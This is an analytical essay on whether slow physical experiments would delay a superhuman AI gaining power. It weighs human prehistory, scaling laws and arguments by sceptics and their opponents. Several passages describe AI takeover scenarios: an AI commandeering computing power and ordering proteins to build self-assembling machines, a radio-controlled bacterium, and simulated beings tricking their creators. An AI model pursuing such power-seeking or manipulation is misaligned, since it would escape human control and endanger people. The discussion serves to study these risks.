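# Would the need for physical experiments slow advanced AI? The argument from humanity's slow rise

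## The long delay before human dominance, and the argument drawn from it

The argument from humanity's slow rise is an objection to the common belief that an artificial intelligence (AI) much cleverer than people would soon become much more powerful than people. *Homo sapiens* has had a large brain for something like 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time it was one fairly rare animal among many. Farming, cities, writing and engines all appeared in the last 4% or so of the period. Sceptics conclude that a good brain was not enough, because people also had to find out how the world works by trying things and waiting to see what happened. They say an AI would also have to wait for results.

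### The dates

| Years ago | What appears | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000–280,000 | Tools of several parts, such as a stone point on a shaft | At least 280,000 in Africa; the older date is tentative |
| about 300,000 | Earliest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens*, with brains of modern size | Experts disagree on which fossils count; proposals for the species' origin run from 230,000 to 1 million |
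| 142,000 | Pierced shell beads in North Africa | A minimum age |
| 100,000–35,000 | Braincase reaches its modern, rounded shape | Experts disagree on whether the brain itself changed |
| 67,800 | Oldest known rock art | A minimum age |
| 50,000–40,000 | Art and ornaments become common | Experts disagree on how sudden this was |
| 11,000 | Farming | Fairly firm |
| 5,200 | Writing, in Mesopotamia | Fairly firm |
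| about 250 | Steam-powered industry, in Britain | Firm |

The 300,000-year figure comes from Jebel Irhoud, a site in Morocco. Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues (2017), in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin of Homo sapiens*, dated the human fossils there to 315,000 years ago, give or take 34,000, using a method that estimates when a stone was last heated. The faces, jaws and teeth look much like those of people today, while the braincases are long, like those of older species. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026), describing Moroccan fossils from about 773,000 years ago, still treat Jebel Irhoud as the earliest *Homo sapiens* yet found. In Live Science's *When did Homo sapiens first appear?*, Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum instead chose a skeleton from Ethiopia, about 230,000 years old, as the oldest that really resembles living people. The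 palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, relying mainly on genetic evidence, put the origin of the species earlier, between 1 million and 700,000 years ago. Any of these dates is compatible with the sceptical argument, since even the youngest is more than 200,000 years before farming.

When the brain became modern matters more, and its size is the easier part of that question to answer. The Jebel Irhoud skulls held brains of about 1,400 millilitres, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018), which is within the range of people alive now.

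Brain shape is harder to study. Brains rot, so researchers work from endocasts, which are casts or scans of the hollow inside the skull. An endocast preserves a brain's size and outline but not its internal wiring. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) compared the endocasts of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils from different periods and found that the older ones were longer and less rounded. Brain shape reached today's range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Much of the rounding is in the parietal lobes and the cerebellum, which are involved in planning, tool use and language, among other things. In babies today, the rounding happens within a few months around birth, a critical time for the brain's wiring. Neubauer and his co-authors therefore suspect that the change in shape went with a change in ability.

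Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, think the human brain has not evolved substantially for 200,000 years. A child's brain has nearly stopped growing by the time the first permanent molars are fully through, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If the brain itself had evolved, fossil children should therefore differ from modern children. The team digitally restored skulls from Herto in Ethiopia and from Qafzeh and Skhul in Israel, and found that the children's endocasts were similar in shape to those of children today, and only the adults' differed. They attribute the adult difference to the growing face and skull base, which reshaped the braincase around the brain.

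Neubauer had already answered a related idea in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, an account of the 2018 study, by pointing out that modern faces and large brains both appeared long before the rounding began and so can hardly have driven it. That is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't explain the evidence from children. Comparing children is the more direct test because it examines the brain before the adult face has formed around it. However, the comparison relies on restored fossils from three sites, and neither team can observe the brain's wiring.

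The dates for tools and art are more problematic. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) lists very early signs of skill, including the use of ochre pigment in Kenya by about 295,000 years ago. Scientific American reports that people in South Africa were putting plant poison on arrow tips by 60,000 years ago. Such poison probably did not kill at once, so the hunters must have planned for the wait. The oldest known rock art, a group of hand stencils in caves on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, is at least 67,800 years old, according to Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2026).

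Archaeologists interpret these scattered finds differently, and *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* summarizes their views. Richard Klein argues for a sudden change about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, which he attributes to a lucky mutation in the brain. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks see a slow build-up in Africa from 200,000 or 150,000 years ago, and Nicholas Conard sees several separate origins. Stibbard-Hawkes reports that opinion over the last decade has leaned towards gradual and patchwork accounts rather than a single revolution.

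The early archaeological record is thin partly because most of what people make decays. Stibbard-Hawkes studied near-complete records of the belongings of three present-day African forager groups, whose minds are as modern as anyone's, and found that these belongings would leave very little lasting trace of art or symbols. A thin record from 200,000 years ago is therefore weak evidence of a lesser mind. But decay does not seem to explain everything. In *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago*, the archaeologists Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2024) corrected the record for the loss of older objects and still found a sharp rise after about 45,000 years ago.

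Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African finds region by region and found no point at which a full set of modern behaviours appears. Innovations appear in different regions at different times and last for different lengths of time, and for long periods little builds on what came before. They see no direct link between this pattern and any simple change in the brain. The pattern may be the most useful finding for the argument about AI, because it suggests that people could invent things long before their inventions began to accumulate.

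The dates are firmer from the start of farming onwards, and the pace is much faster. *Circling the drain*, an article on the extinction crisis, estimates that there were about 4 million people when farming began. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* gives figures of about 600 million for 1700 and more than 8 billion for 2023. So the species took nearly its whole history to reach 4 million, and then multiplied about two-thousandfold in 11,000 years.

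By total weight, a crude measure of dominance, humans and their domesticated mammals only drew level with wild mammals around the 1850s. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025), in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, estimate that each group then weighed roughly 200 million tonnes. Humans and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's summary of the work.

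Humans had some power earlier. Our World in Data reports that the total weight of land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to 90 million 10,000 years ago, mostly before farming began. It links the longer decline of wild mammals particularly to the spread of humans across the planet. If reducing the number of large animals counts as dominance, the delay was shorter than the 1850s figure suggests, though still very long.

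### Why the delay matters for AI

Gorillas are far stronger than humans, yet humans decide whether gorillas keep their forests. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and many others who worry about AI argue that if intelligence put humans in charge of gorillas, a machine more intelligent than humans by a similar margin would end up in charge of humans.

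Humans have both cleverer brains and more accumulated tools and know-how than gorillas, so this comparison can't show how much each advantage contributes. Comparing modern humans with early humans helps separate the two. Someone living 150,000 years ago had a brain about as large as a modern engineer's and, if Zollikofer and colleagues are right, much the same in other respects, but could not have smelted copper. Most of the engineer's advantage over that ancestor therefore comes from accumulated tools and know-how.

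The inference from human history to AI works only if intelligence brings power by itself, and fairly soon. Human history supports the weaker claim that intelligence brings power when combined with something else, and perhaps only after a very long delay.

The length of the delay depends on the dispute over brain shape. If the brain has been essentially modern for 200,000 years, then about 190,000 years passed before anyone farmed. If the rounding of the skull marks a real gain in ability, the delay began as late as 35,000 years ago and lasted some 24,000 years for farming and 30,000 for writing. Either way, it was far longer than the years or decades that people worried about AI have in mind. But the later date does help the usual claim in one respect, because art and ornaments would then have become common at about the time the brain was reaching its present form, as one would expect if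 better brains bring results reasonably quickly.

### The argument in four steps

The writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher Katja Grace are among those who have argued along sceptical lines, with differences of emphasis. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The brains were there early. Humans had roughly modern brains long before they had much power over the rest of the planet.
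2. Power waited on knowledge, and people won that knowledge by slow testing against the physical world.
3. An AI faces the same wait. However fast it thinks, a crop still takes a season to grow.
4. So fast thinking will not bring fast power.

The second and third steps rest on a general claim, called the experimentation bottleneck, that progress is limited by how fast tests on the world return results, not by how fast anyone thinks. A kitchen example can illustrate most of the few terms needed to state this claim precisely.

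*Latency* is the time one experiment takes from start to result. If a loaf needs an hour in the oven, its latency is one hour, no matter how skilled the baker is. *Throughput* is the number of experiments someone can run in a given period. A baker whose oven holds twelve loaves can test twelve recipes an hour. Buying a second oven doubles the throughput but doesn't change the latency.

A *serial round* is a batch of experiments that run at the same time, and whose results the experimenter needs before choosing the next batch. A baker who bakes twelve loaves, tastes them all and only then decides on the next twelve has finished one round. Suppose that a good recipe takes five rounds, with ten minutes of thought between one and the next. The whole job takes five hours and forty minutes. A baker who thought instantly would save the forty minutes and no more, and that is the sceptics' point in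 miniature. (A baker clever enough to get there in two rounds would save three and a half hours, which is roughly where their opponents put the weight.)

*Parallel copies* are many instances of one AI model working at once. Copies multiply the amount of thinking, and with enough equipment they can also get more physical work done at the same time. But adding copies doesn't speed up a process that takes a fixed time, such as baking a loaf of bread.

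The last term, "power", appears in the conclusion and could mean several things. The strongest meaning is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. Late in a game of Monopoly, one player sometimes owns so many hotels that the others could not win even by pooling their money, although play continues. An AI could become rich or influential with much less than a decisive advantage, so evidence that such an advantage would come slowly is not evidence that every kind of power would.

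The first two premises are about the past, and testing them means asking what held early humans back. Fossils are reasonable evidence that the brains came early, but they cannot establish why power came late. Slow testing is one possible explanation, and small, scattered populations are another. If something other than slow testing was the real obstacle, the delay happened as the sceptics describe but had little to do with experiments.

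The third premise extends the argument from humans to machines, and evidence from prehistory cannot settle whether that step is sound. That depends on how many rounds of experiment a better mind would need, how far speed and parallel copies can shorten a series of experiments, and what AI systems have achieved so far, both in fields where the whole experiment runs on a computer and in laboratories where they must wait for physical samples.

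Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if gaining power also requires new knowledge that only experiments can supply. An AI can draw on written science, which early humans lacked. If it could overpower its rivals using what people already know, it could gain power quickly even if new experiments were as slow as the sceptics say.

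## The sceptical view: power comes from slow testing against the world

Sceptics give three reasons for thinking that an AI would have to wait for results from the physical world, and they often fail to distinguish them. The first is that tests take time, however fast anyone thinks. The second is that even a very good mind can learn only so much from a given amount of data. The third is that humans owe their power more to large societies than to their own brains, so one clever machine would not get far by itself. Humanity's slow rise is compatible with all three, but they lead to different forecasts for AI. The third, taken alone, gives no reason to expect AI to gain power slowly.

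### Tests take calendar time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, that the time physical experiments take would slow even a superhuman AI. He was answering people who expected a "singularity", a point at which machines cleverer than humans design still cleverer ones and soon solve every technical problem. In one scenario that Kelly quotes, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold, and emails rush orders to laboratories that make proteins to order. The proteins arrive two days later and, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly imagines a superhuman AI appearing on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the singularity's best-known proponent, Ray Kurzweil, and predicts that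 "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that anyone clever enough can solve any problem just by thinking about it. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the published biology and thinking about it, because the necessary measurements don't exist yet. Someone has to make them, and most experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would still have to wait for real cells to check the simulation. Similarly, he argues that without a collider, even people a thousand times smarter than today's physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles.

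The cell and the collider involve different delays. An experiment on ageing is slow because the cells or animals have to age. In a collider, the collisions take a tiny fraction of a second, but building the machine takes years. An AI that was good at managing construction, or that found a way to make do with a smaller collider, would shorten the wait for particle physics. It couldn't shorten a study that must follow mice until they die, unless some quicker measurement could stand in for their deaths.

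Drug development has both kinds of delay. Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, describes the stages in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Chemists need days or weeks to make a candidate molecule, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Some effects show up only after decades. Luuk argues that intelligence helps most when tests are slow and expensive, because people could simply try everything if tests were quick and cheap, but that even the cleverest researcher has to wait for each slow result. This is true, but a cleverer researcher may need fewer tests, like the baker who succeeds in two rounds. In Luuk's own computer simulation, cleverer agents have a large advantage when tests are slow and expensive.

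Neither writer claims that AI would change little. Kelly expects a superhuman AI to speed up discovery, perhaps a good deal, and denies only that the major results would come immediately or within a year. Luuk counts anything from minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and months to years as slow, so an AI that took three years to overtake every human institution would count as slow, though it probably wouldn't seem slow to governments.

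Some of the delay comes from people's unwillingness to take risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and the data from those drives improved the software further. This took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and developers could expand each round of testing only so far. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever learning means experimenting on people or organizations, from drug trials to economic policy. They also point out that much of an organization's knowledge is tacit, meaning it is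 never written down, so an AI may have to go through the loop separately in each industry or even each firm.

This limit applies only to those who respect it. A developer or an AI that didn't mind killing pedestrians could have collected driving data much faster, though being ruthless would not speed up the processes in a cell.

Protein folding has fared best of the steps in the scenario quoted above. In 2024 David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design and structure prediction, as Manyika (2026) notes in *Introductory Notes*. AlphaFold, the program that Hassabis and Jumper's team built, can predict in minutes or hours a protein shape that a laboratory might once have spent months or years determining. Kelly never said that computers couldn't solve folding in particular, but he did treat the whole scenario as a fantasy, and one of its main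 steps has now largely happened.

However, AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century. It didn't succeed by thought alone, but by getting more out of past experiments it replaced many future ones, which is more than Kelly allowed for. The rest of the scenario, in which a self-assembling machine follows two days later, has not come true. The collider example has held up well. Luuk points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012.

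### Data sets the limit

Existing data may hold answers that nobody has yet extracted, but *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, is discouraging about how far a better mind could get with such data. It builds on *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits the rise of humans to culture. The essay argues that most of what people call intelligence is knowledge that somebody else had to collect.

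The essay distinguishes three regimes of learning:

- **Biological evolution.** Genes vary, selection keeps some of them, and a species adapts over many generations.
- **Neural learning.** One animal adapts during its own life, as when a child learns by trial and error to catch a ball. What it has learned dies with it.
- **Cultural evolution.** Individuals copy what others have already worked out, so discoveries outlive their discoverers and pile up.

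Copying an idea is faster than inventing it. Small children learn to count to a hundred, but *Limits to Learning* doubts that anyone raised without the idea of counting would invent it in a lifetime. Generations of Romans, no less intelligent than people today, never came up with the Hindu-Arabic numerals that schoolchildren now use. Once people reach the limit of what their culture knows, they have nothing left to copy and must go back to trial and error, and most new ideas fail.

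On this view, training a language model on human writing is a form of copying. A model that had absorbed everything people ever wrote would know what people have found out, but to discover anything new it would face the same slow search as everyone else. The essay presents readers with a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years.

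*Limits to Learning* finds support in scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers have fitted to the results of training many language models of different sizes. A common version is

$$\text{error} = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of text it learns from, and the other letters are constants. The essay treats *N* as a measure of thinking and *D* as a measure of observing. If the amount of text is fixed and the model grows without limit, the middle term shrinks towards zero but the last term does not change. So no amount of thinking, in this sense, can make up for missing observations.

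The essay uses the same idea to explain an apparent counterexample, AlphaGo Zero, a program that needed only days to surpass what people had learned about the board game Go over centuries. It learned so quickly because it could generate its own data, playing itself as many times as needed under rules that determined who won. This method isn't available for most of the world, which has no such rules for a computer to run.

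The formula is weaker evidence about scientific discovery than it looks. It describes a model reading text that somebody else gathered, and it counts all text equally. An experimenter chooses what to observe, and one well-chosen measurement can be worth more than thousands of routine ones. The constants depend on how people train the model, and a more sample-efficient method reaches the same error with less text. *N* also excludes the time a finished model spends reasoning about a question, which is closer to what most people mean by thinking. The scaling laws are good evidence that a bigger model cannot fully replace data, but they don't show how little data a much better learner would need.

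A reader raised a version of this objection in a comment on the essay, saying that intelligence has to do with how fast one learns. The essayist agreed that a bigger model or a person with a higher IQ learns more from the same data, but thought that the gains taper off quickly and that more data soon matters more. How quickly they taper off is an empirical question that the scaling laws settle only for the kind of training they describe.

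Luuk makes a related argument about Archimedes, who worked out the law of the lever and the volume of the sphere more than two thousand years ago. Luuk considers him about as gifted as Gauss or Einstein, and asks why he did not also discover the normal distribution, prove Fermat's Last Theorem or arrive at the theory of relativity. Luuk's answer is that too many steps were missing. On an illustrative scale that starts from prehistoric knowledge and reaches relativity at step 1,000, Archimedes stood at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Archimedes had no algebraic notation, no calculus, no detailed record of the planets' movements and no Michelson–Morley experiment, the 1887 test that failed to find any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. Luuk argues that a superintelligent AI would be just as stuck at the edge of present knowledge.

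But only some of the missing steps needed experiments. Brahe had to spend years measuring the positions of planets, and somebody had to build the Michelson–Morley apparatus, but algebraic notation and calculus came mostly from thinking. Two of the three achievements that Archimedes missed, the normal distribution and Fermat's Last Theorem, belong to mathematics, which Luuk elsewhere accepts as an exception to the need for experiments. A mind that thought a million times faster than Archimedes might have completed the mathematical steps in an afternoon, but it would then have had to wait for the measurements. The story is strong evidence that knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, but much weaker evidence that this process must be slow.

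*Limits to Learning* makes its boldest claim about tasks nobody has done before. An AI that tried to take over the world would have no practice at it and no one to imitate, so it would have to learn by trying. With "overwhelming likelihood" it would fail first, in ways that people would notice. The essay's examples include explorers who starved in the Arctic because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of shelter, hunting and clothing. Even the moon landing, which looks like a triumph of planning, came after exhaustive practice in simulators and years of expensive rocket failures.

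The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 was the first of its design ever set off. Its builders were confident it would work because they had measured how the uranium behaved and tested the parts. They needed data, so the example doesn't refute the general view that knowledge comes from observation, but it does undermine the comforting claim that an ambitious plan must first fail in public. Tests of the parts can be small, and an observer might not recognize what they are for.

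The example also shows a weakness in Luuk's definitions. Luuk counts a proposition as knowledge only once an experiment has confirmed it, which makes experiments necessary for new knowledge about the physical world almost by definition. By that standard, the bomb's designers did not know it would work, but they were able to use it anyway. An AI that acted on well-founded guesses would take more risks but face less delay than one that waited for confirmation.

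### Power belongs to societies

Katja Grace's version of scepticism starts from who has power, and has little to do with experiments. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought to him from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and almost any information he wants. Much of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. He also benefits from coordination through banks, trade and instant messages, on a scale Alice could not have known.

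Grace doubts that intelligence brings large advantages even among people who share the same tools and knowledge, since geniuses today live much like everyone else. She cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far from enough to let them rule the world. This evidence is of limited use for AI, though, because the range of human intelligence may be narrow compared with the gap between people and a future machine.

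In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They too attribute the gap between modern and early humans to knowledge and technology, and they call modern humans in a sense already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology. They conclude that people who use AI as a tool will become more powerful as AI improves, so the relevant rival of an advanced AI is a human with another AI, not an unaided human.

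Grace applies her argument to weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. The mathematician John von Neumann, who was famous for his intelligence, joined it, but his arrival did not make the remaining work quick. Grace argues that people who fear that an AI somewhat smarter than a human would soon invent weapons better than any humans have are comparing one mind with the output of a whole society, and are therefore wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

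This is a strong objection to stories about a lone machine that is only moderately superhuman, and Grace limits it to those stories. A group of AI systems could together be more capable than a large number of people, and she guesses that AI will be better than humans at using what humanity has written down and at coordinating.

### What each claim would mean for AI

An AI could escape one of these limits and still run into another.

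| Claim | What an AI would run short of | What would help | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests take calendar time | Time, while each round of tests finishes | Quicker tests, or fewer rounds | More copies thinking about the same pending test |
| Data sets the limit | Informative observations | More instruments, neglected old data, or better sample efficiency | More thought about data that have nothing left to give |
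| Power belongs to societies | Shared knowledge, tools and partners | Many copies that pool what they learn, and access to human institutions | One AI becoming somewhat cleverer |

A plant breeder who goes from a hundred plots of wheat to a million gets far more data each summer, but still has to wait for one generation to grow before choosing the parents of the next. An AI searching an archive of old telescope images is limited by data instead. It can start at once and work as fast as its computers allow, but after it has found everything the images contain, it can learn more only from new observations.

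The claim about societies differs from the others in how easily AI could meet its demands. A human society grows slowly because each new member takes about twenty years to raise and has to learn everything from the beginning. A company that has trained one AI can run as many copies as its computers allow, and every copy starts with all that the original learned. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* calls intelligence "fundamentally social", much as Grace does, and concludes optimistically that AI agents, like brains and societies, can become more capable as they increase in scale, although size alone is not enough. *Limits to Learning* is more pessimistic, arguing that a single AI could not threaten humanity's existence, but that a large group of AI agents running part of the economy could develop a culture of their own, until people could no longer manage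 without them.

The Manhattan Project shows that the social argument by itself implies little delay. A hundred thousand people working for three years do 300,000 years of work. If all of that work were thinking, a million copies of an AI, each only as good and as fast as one person, would finish it in less than four months. But most of the project's workers built and ran the huge plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and extra minds do not make a plant separate uranium any faster. The argument implies a substantial delay only if it includes physical work and tests.

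The same distinction affects what we can learn from prehistory. *Limits to Learning* says that the main obstacle for early humans was keeping knowledge, because discoveries died with their discoverers until people became good at imitating one another. Knowledge in software is much easier to keep, since anyone can store the software and copy it exactly. If lost knowledge explains most of the human delay, an AI would avoid most of that delay. The essay's account of human history therefore gives little support to its forecast of slow progress, which depends on the separate claim that going beyond the human record takes new trial and error.

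People could also slow AI down by withholding what it needs. Grace observes that a person's power depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them and grant them rights, and that humans may decide not to do these things for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how long organizations take to change. Electricity made no clear difference to productivity until nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI itself, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems do learn to improve themselves.

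These limits depend on AI needing human cooperation. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything. Their case that society can cope with misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. An AI that meant to seize power would be in the attacker's position, so slow adoption of new tools by offices and factories would do little to hold it back.

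## The opposing view: better minds need fewer and faster experiments

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that came before his book of the same name, calls human brain power arguably the chief limit on how fast civilization develops, because every invention and theory had to come from somebody's brain. The sceptics think the main limit is the time it takes to get test results.

Some inventions arrived long after people had everything they needed to make them. *Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply to Kevin Kelly, gives the hot-air balloon as an example. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials, but the first balloon on record flew in 1783. A balloon experiment takes an afternoon, so slow experiments don't explain the delay. Similarly, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and more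 than 1,400 years passed before anyone made something as complex. But a lack of cleverness may not explain these delays either. The blogger doesn't know why it took so long for anyone to make such complex gears again, and thinks it possible that no society in between was large and stable enough to do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make a more detailed case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, much as a faster car can't shorten the time a shopper spends choosing groceries. But they think the wait would be much shorter than most people expect, because thought can often replace an experiment or speed it up.

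### Six substitutes for slow experiments

Data from past experiments and observations can reduce the need for new ones. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used old records of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet whose pull would explain why Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position on the first night they looked. Yudkowsky and Soares give the more recent example of AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. The simulators work because people measured how objects move long before anyone built the robots.

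If old data won't do, there may be a quicker test that is about as reliable. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that a clock in orbit runs at a different rate from one on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that anyone with spaceflight could therefore test the theory in less than a day, without waiting for an eclipse. (Anyone without spaceflight would have to develop it first, and that took rather longer.)

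Another option is to run many rough tests at once. Drug companies do this with high-throughput screening, in which robots put thousands of chemicals into tiny wells of cells or proteins and record which ones have an effect. Averaging 100 runs of a noisy test cuts its random error to a tenth, but it doesn't correct an error that all 100 runs share. For example, repeating a test on tumour cells in a dish won't show that the liver breaks the drug down.

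Researchers can also combine tests and work out the individual results afterwards. Suppose exactly one of 128 blood samples carries an infection. Testing them one at a time could take 127 tests. Instead, a laboratory can number the samples from 0 to 127 in binary, using seven digits each, and prepare seven pools. A sample goes into pool 1 if its first digit is a 1, into pool 2 if its second digit is a 1, and so on. Reading each positive result as a 1 and each negative result as a 0 gives the number of the infected sample. All seven tests can run at the same time, so the job takes one round. With several infected samples, the laboratory needs more pools and the results are harder to interpret, but a very fast thinker would gladly accept harder analysis in return for fewer tests.

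Better apparatus can make each test faster. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one by one. The bacterium might even respond to radio signals, so that the AI could direct it without waiting for human technicians. Machines that read DNA, discussed below, are a real example of faster apparatus.

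Finally, a designer can build something that works whichever theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that didn't. The usual account is that a 1977 test satellite had one clock, with a correction that controllers could switch on from the ground. Either way, nobody had to settle the question before the launch. This approach fails if the truth is something the designer never thought of, or if preparing for every possibility is too expensive or too harmful, as it would be to give a patient ten drugs in case one of them is right.

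Pooling and parallel runs would not shorten a study that follows mice until they die. Measuring a sign of ageing that appears sooner would shorten it, but someone would have to check that sign against whole lifetimes, unless the records of earlier studies already allowed that. *Think Twice* suggests asking how to repair cells instead. People might live indefinitely if doctors could repair damage to their cells faster than it built up, and that might take far less knowledge than fully understanding how cells age. The blogger imagines a better mind learning from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. That may be possible, but somebody would still have to wait to see whether the treated patients stayed young.

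Human engineers already put more thought into a design when it is harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes. Programmers often write software quickly and then fix it where it breaks, while engineers spend years getting a probe right and equip it with instruments they can later use for unplanned experiments. The comparison is fair, but probe builders also test the parts on Earth, and they understand the physics of spaceflight far better than biologists understand how a new drug will act in the body.

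### What speed adds

In his 2014 book, Bostrom uses the term *speed superintelligence* for a mind that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the best-known passage, which imagines a computer copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the 10,000-times mind could watch it fall for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, so the real figure is nearer an hour and a quarter.)

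Faster thinking alone makes the sceptics' problem more obvious. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's, a day-long experiment would seem to last 27 years. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes his suggestion that such a mind might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Small tools can move faster than large ones, but neither approach would speed up an experiment that has to wait for a crop to grow.

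Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply. They imagine a civilization of people like Marie Curie, Steve Jobs and John von Neumann, running at 10,000 times human speed. These people would notice that they spent most of their time waiting for results, and would work on shortening the wait. Each day would give them 27 years of thinking time to prepare the next experiment. They would presumably prepare it very well, although it's hard to believe that the 27th year would improve the plan as much as the first. The value of the extra thought depends on how much they could still learn from the data they already had.

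### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about learning a great deal from very little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common, the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a binary code. They stop after about a month and a half, having sent about four million bits. The bits form a picture, and after years of study two theories of what it shows remain. Ten years later a second picture arrives and fits only one of them, in which the objects move in a space of five dimensions. To avoid fooling themselves, the physicists show bright students only the first 32 rows of a picture and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224.

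Earth turns out to be a simulation, and the senders are slow and not very bright. The humans learn the senders' physics and biology, trick one of them into mixing some vials, and soon have tiny machines working in the outside world. This takes half a billion years for the humans, but only three days from the start of the conversation for the senders. In the story, the humans stand for an AI and the senders for us.

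Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and be seriously considering it, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from given data, but thinks it lies far beyond anything humans have managed. On average, one new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Ten bits can therefore pick out one possibility from 1,024 equally likely ones, and four million bits can pick one from a number of possibilities more than a million digits long. *Solomonoff induction* is a mathematical ideal of learning that makes full use of such evidence. It considers every computer program that might have produced the data and gives each one a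 starting weight of

$$2^{-L}$$

where *L* is the program's length in bits. A program one bit longer counts for half as much, so simple explanations start ahead. The ideal learner then discards every program whose output doesn't match what it sees. No real machine could do this, because it would need infinite computing power.

However, most of the bits in a video are nearly worthless for this purpose. As Yudkowsky himself says, repeated information adds nothing, and a bit unrelated to a question can't help answer it. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal applies these points to the falling apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal grants that an AI might learn from two frames that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and from a third that their speed can change. But further frames soon add little, since the twenty-first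 mostly repeats what the first twenty showed.

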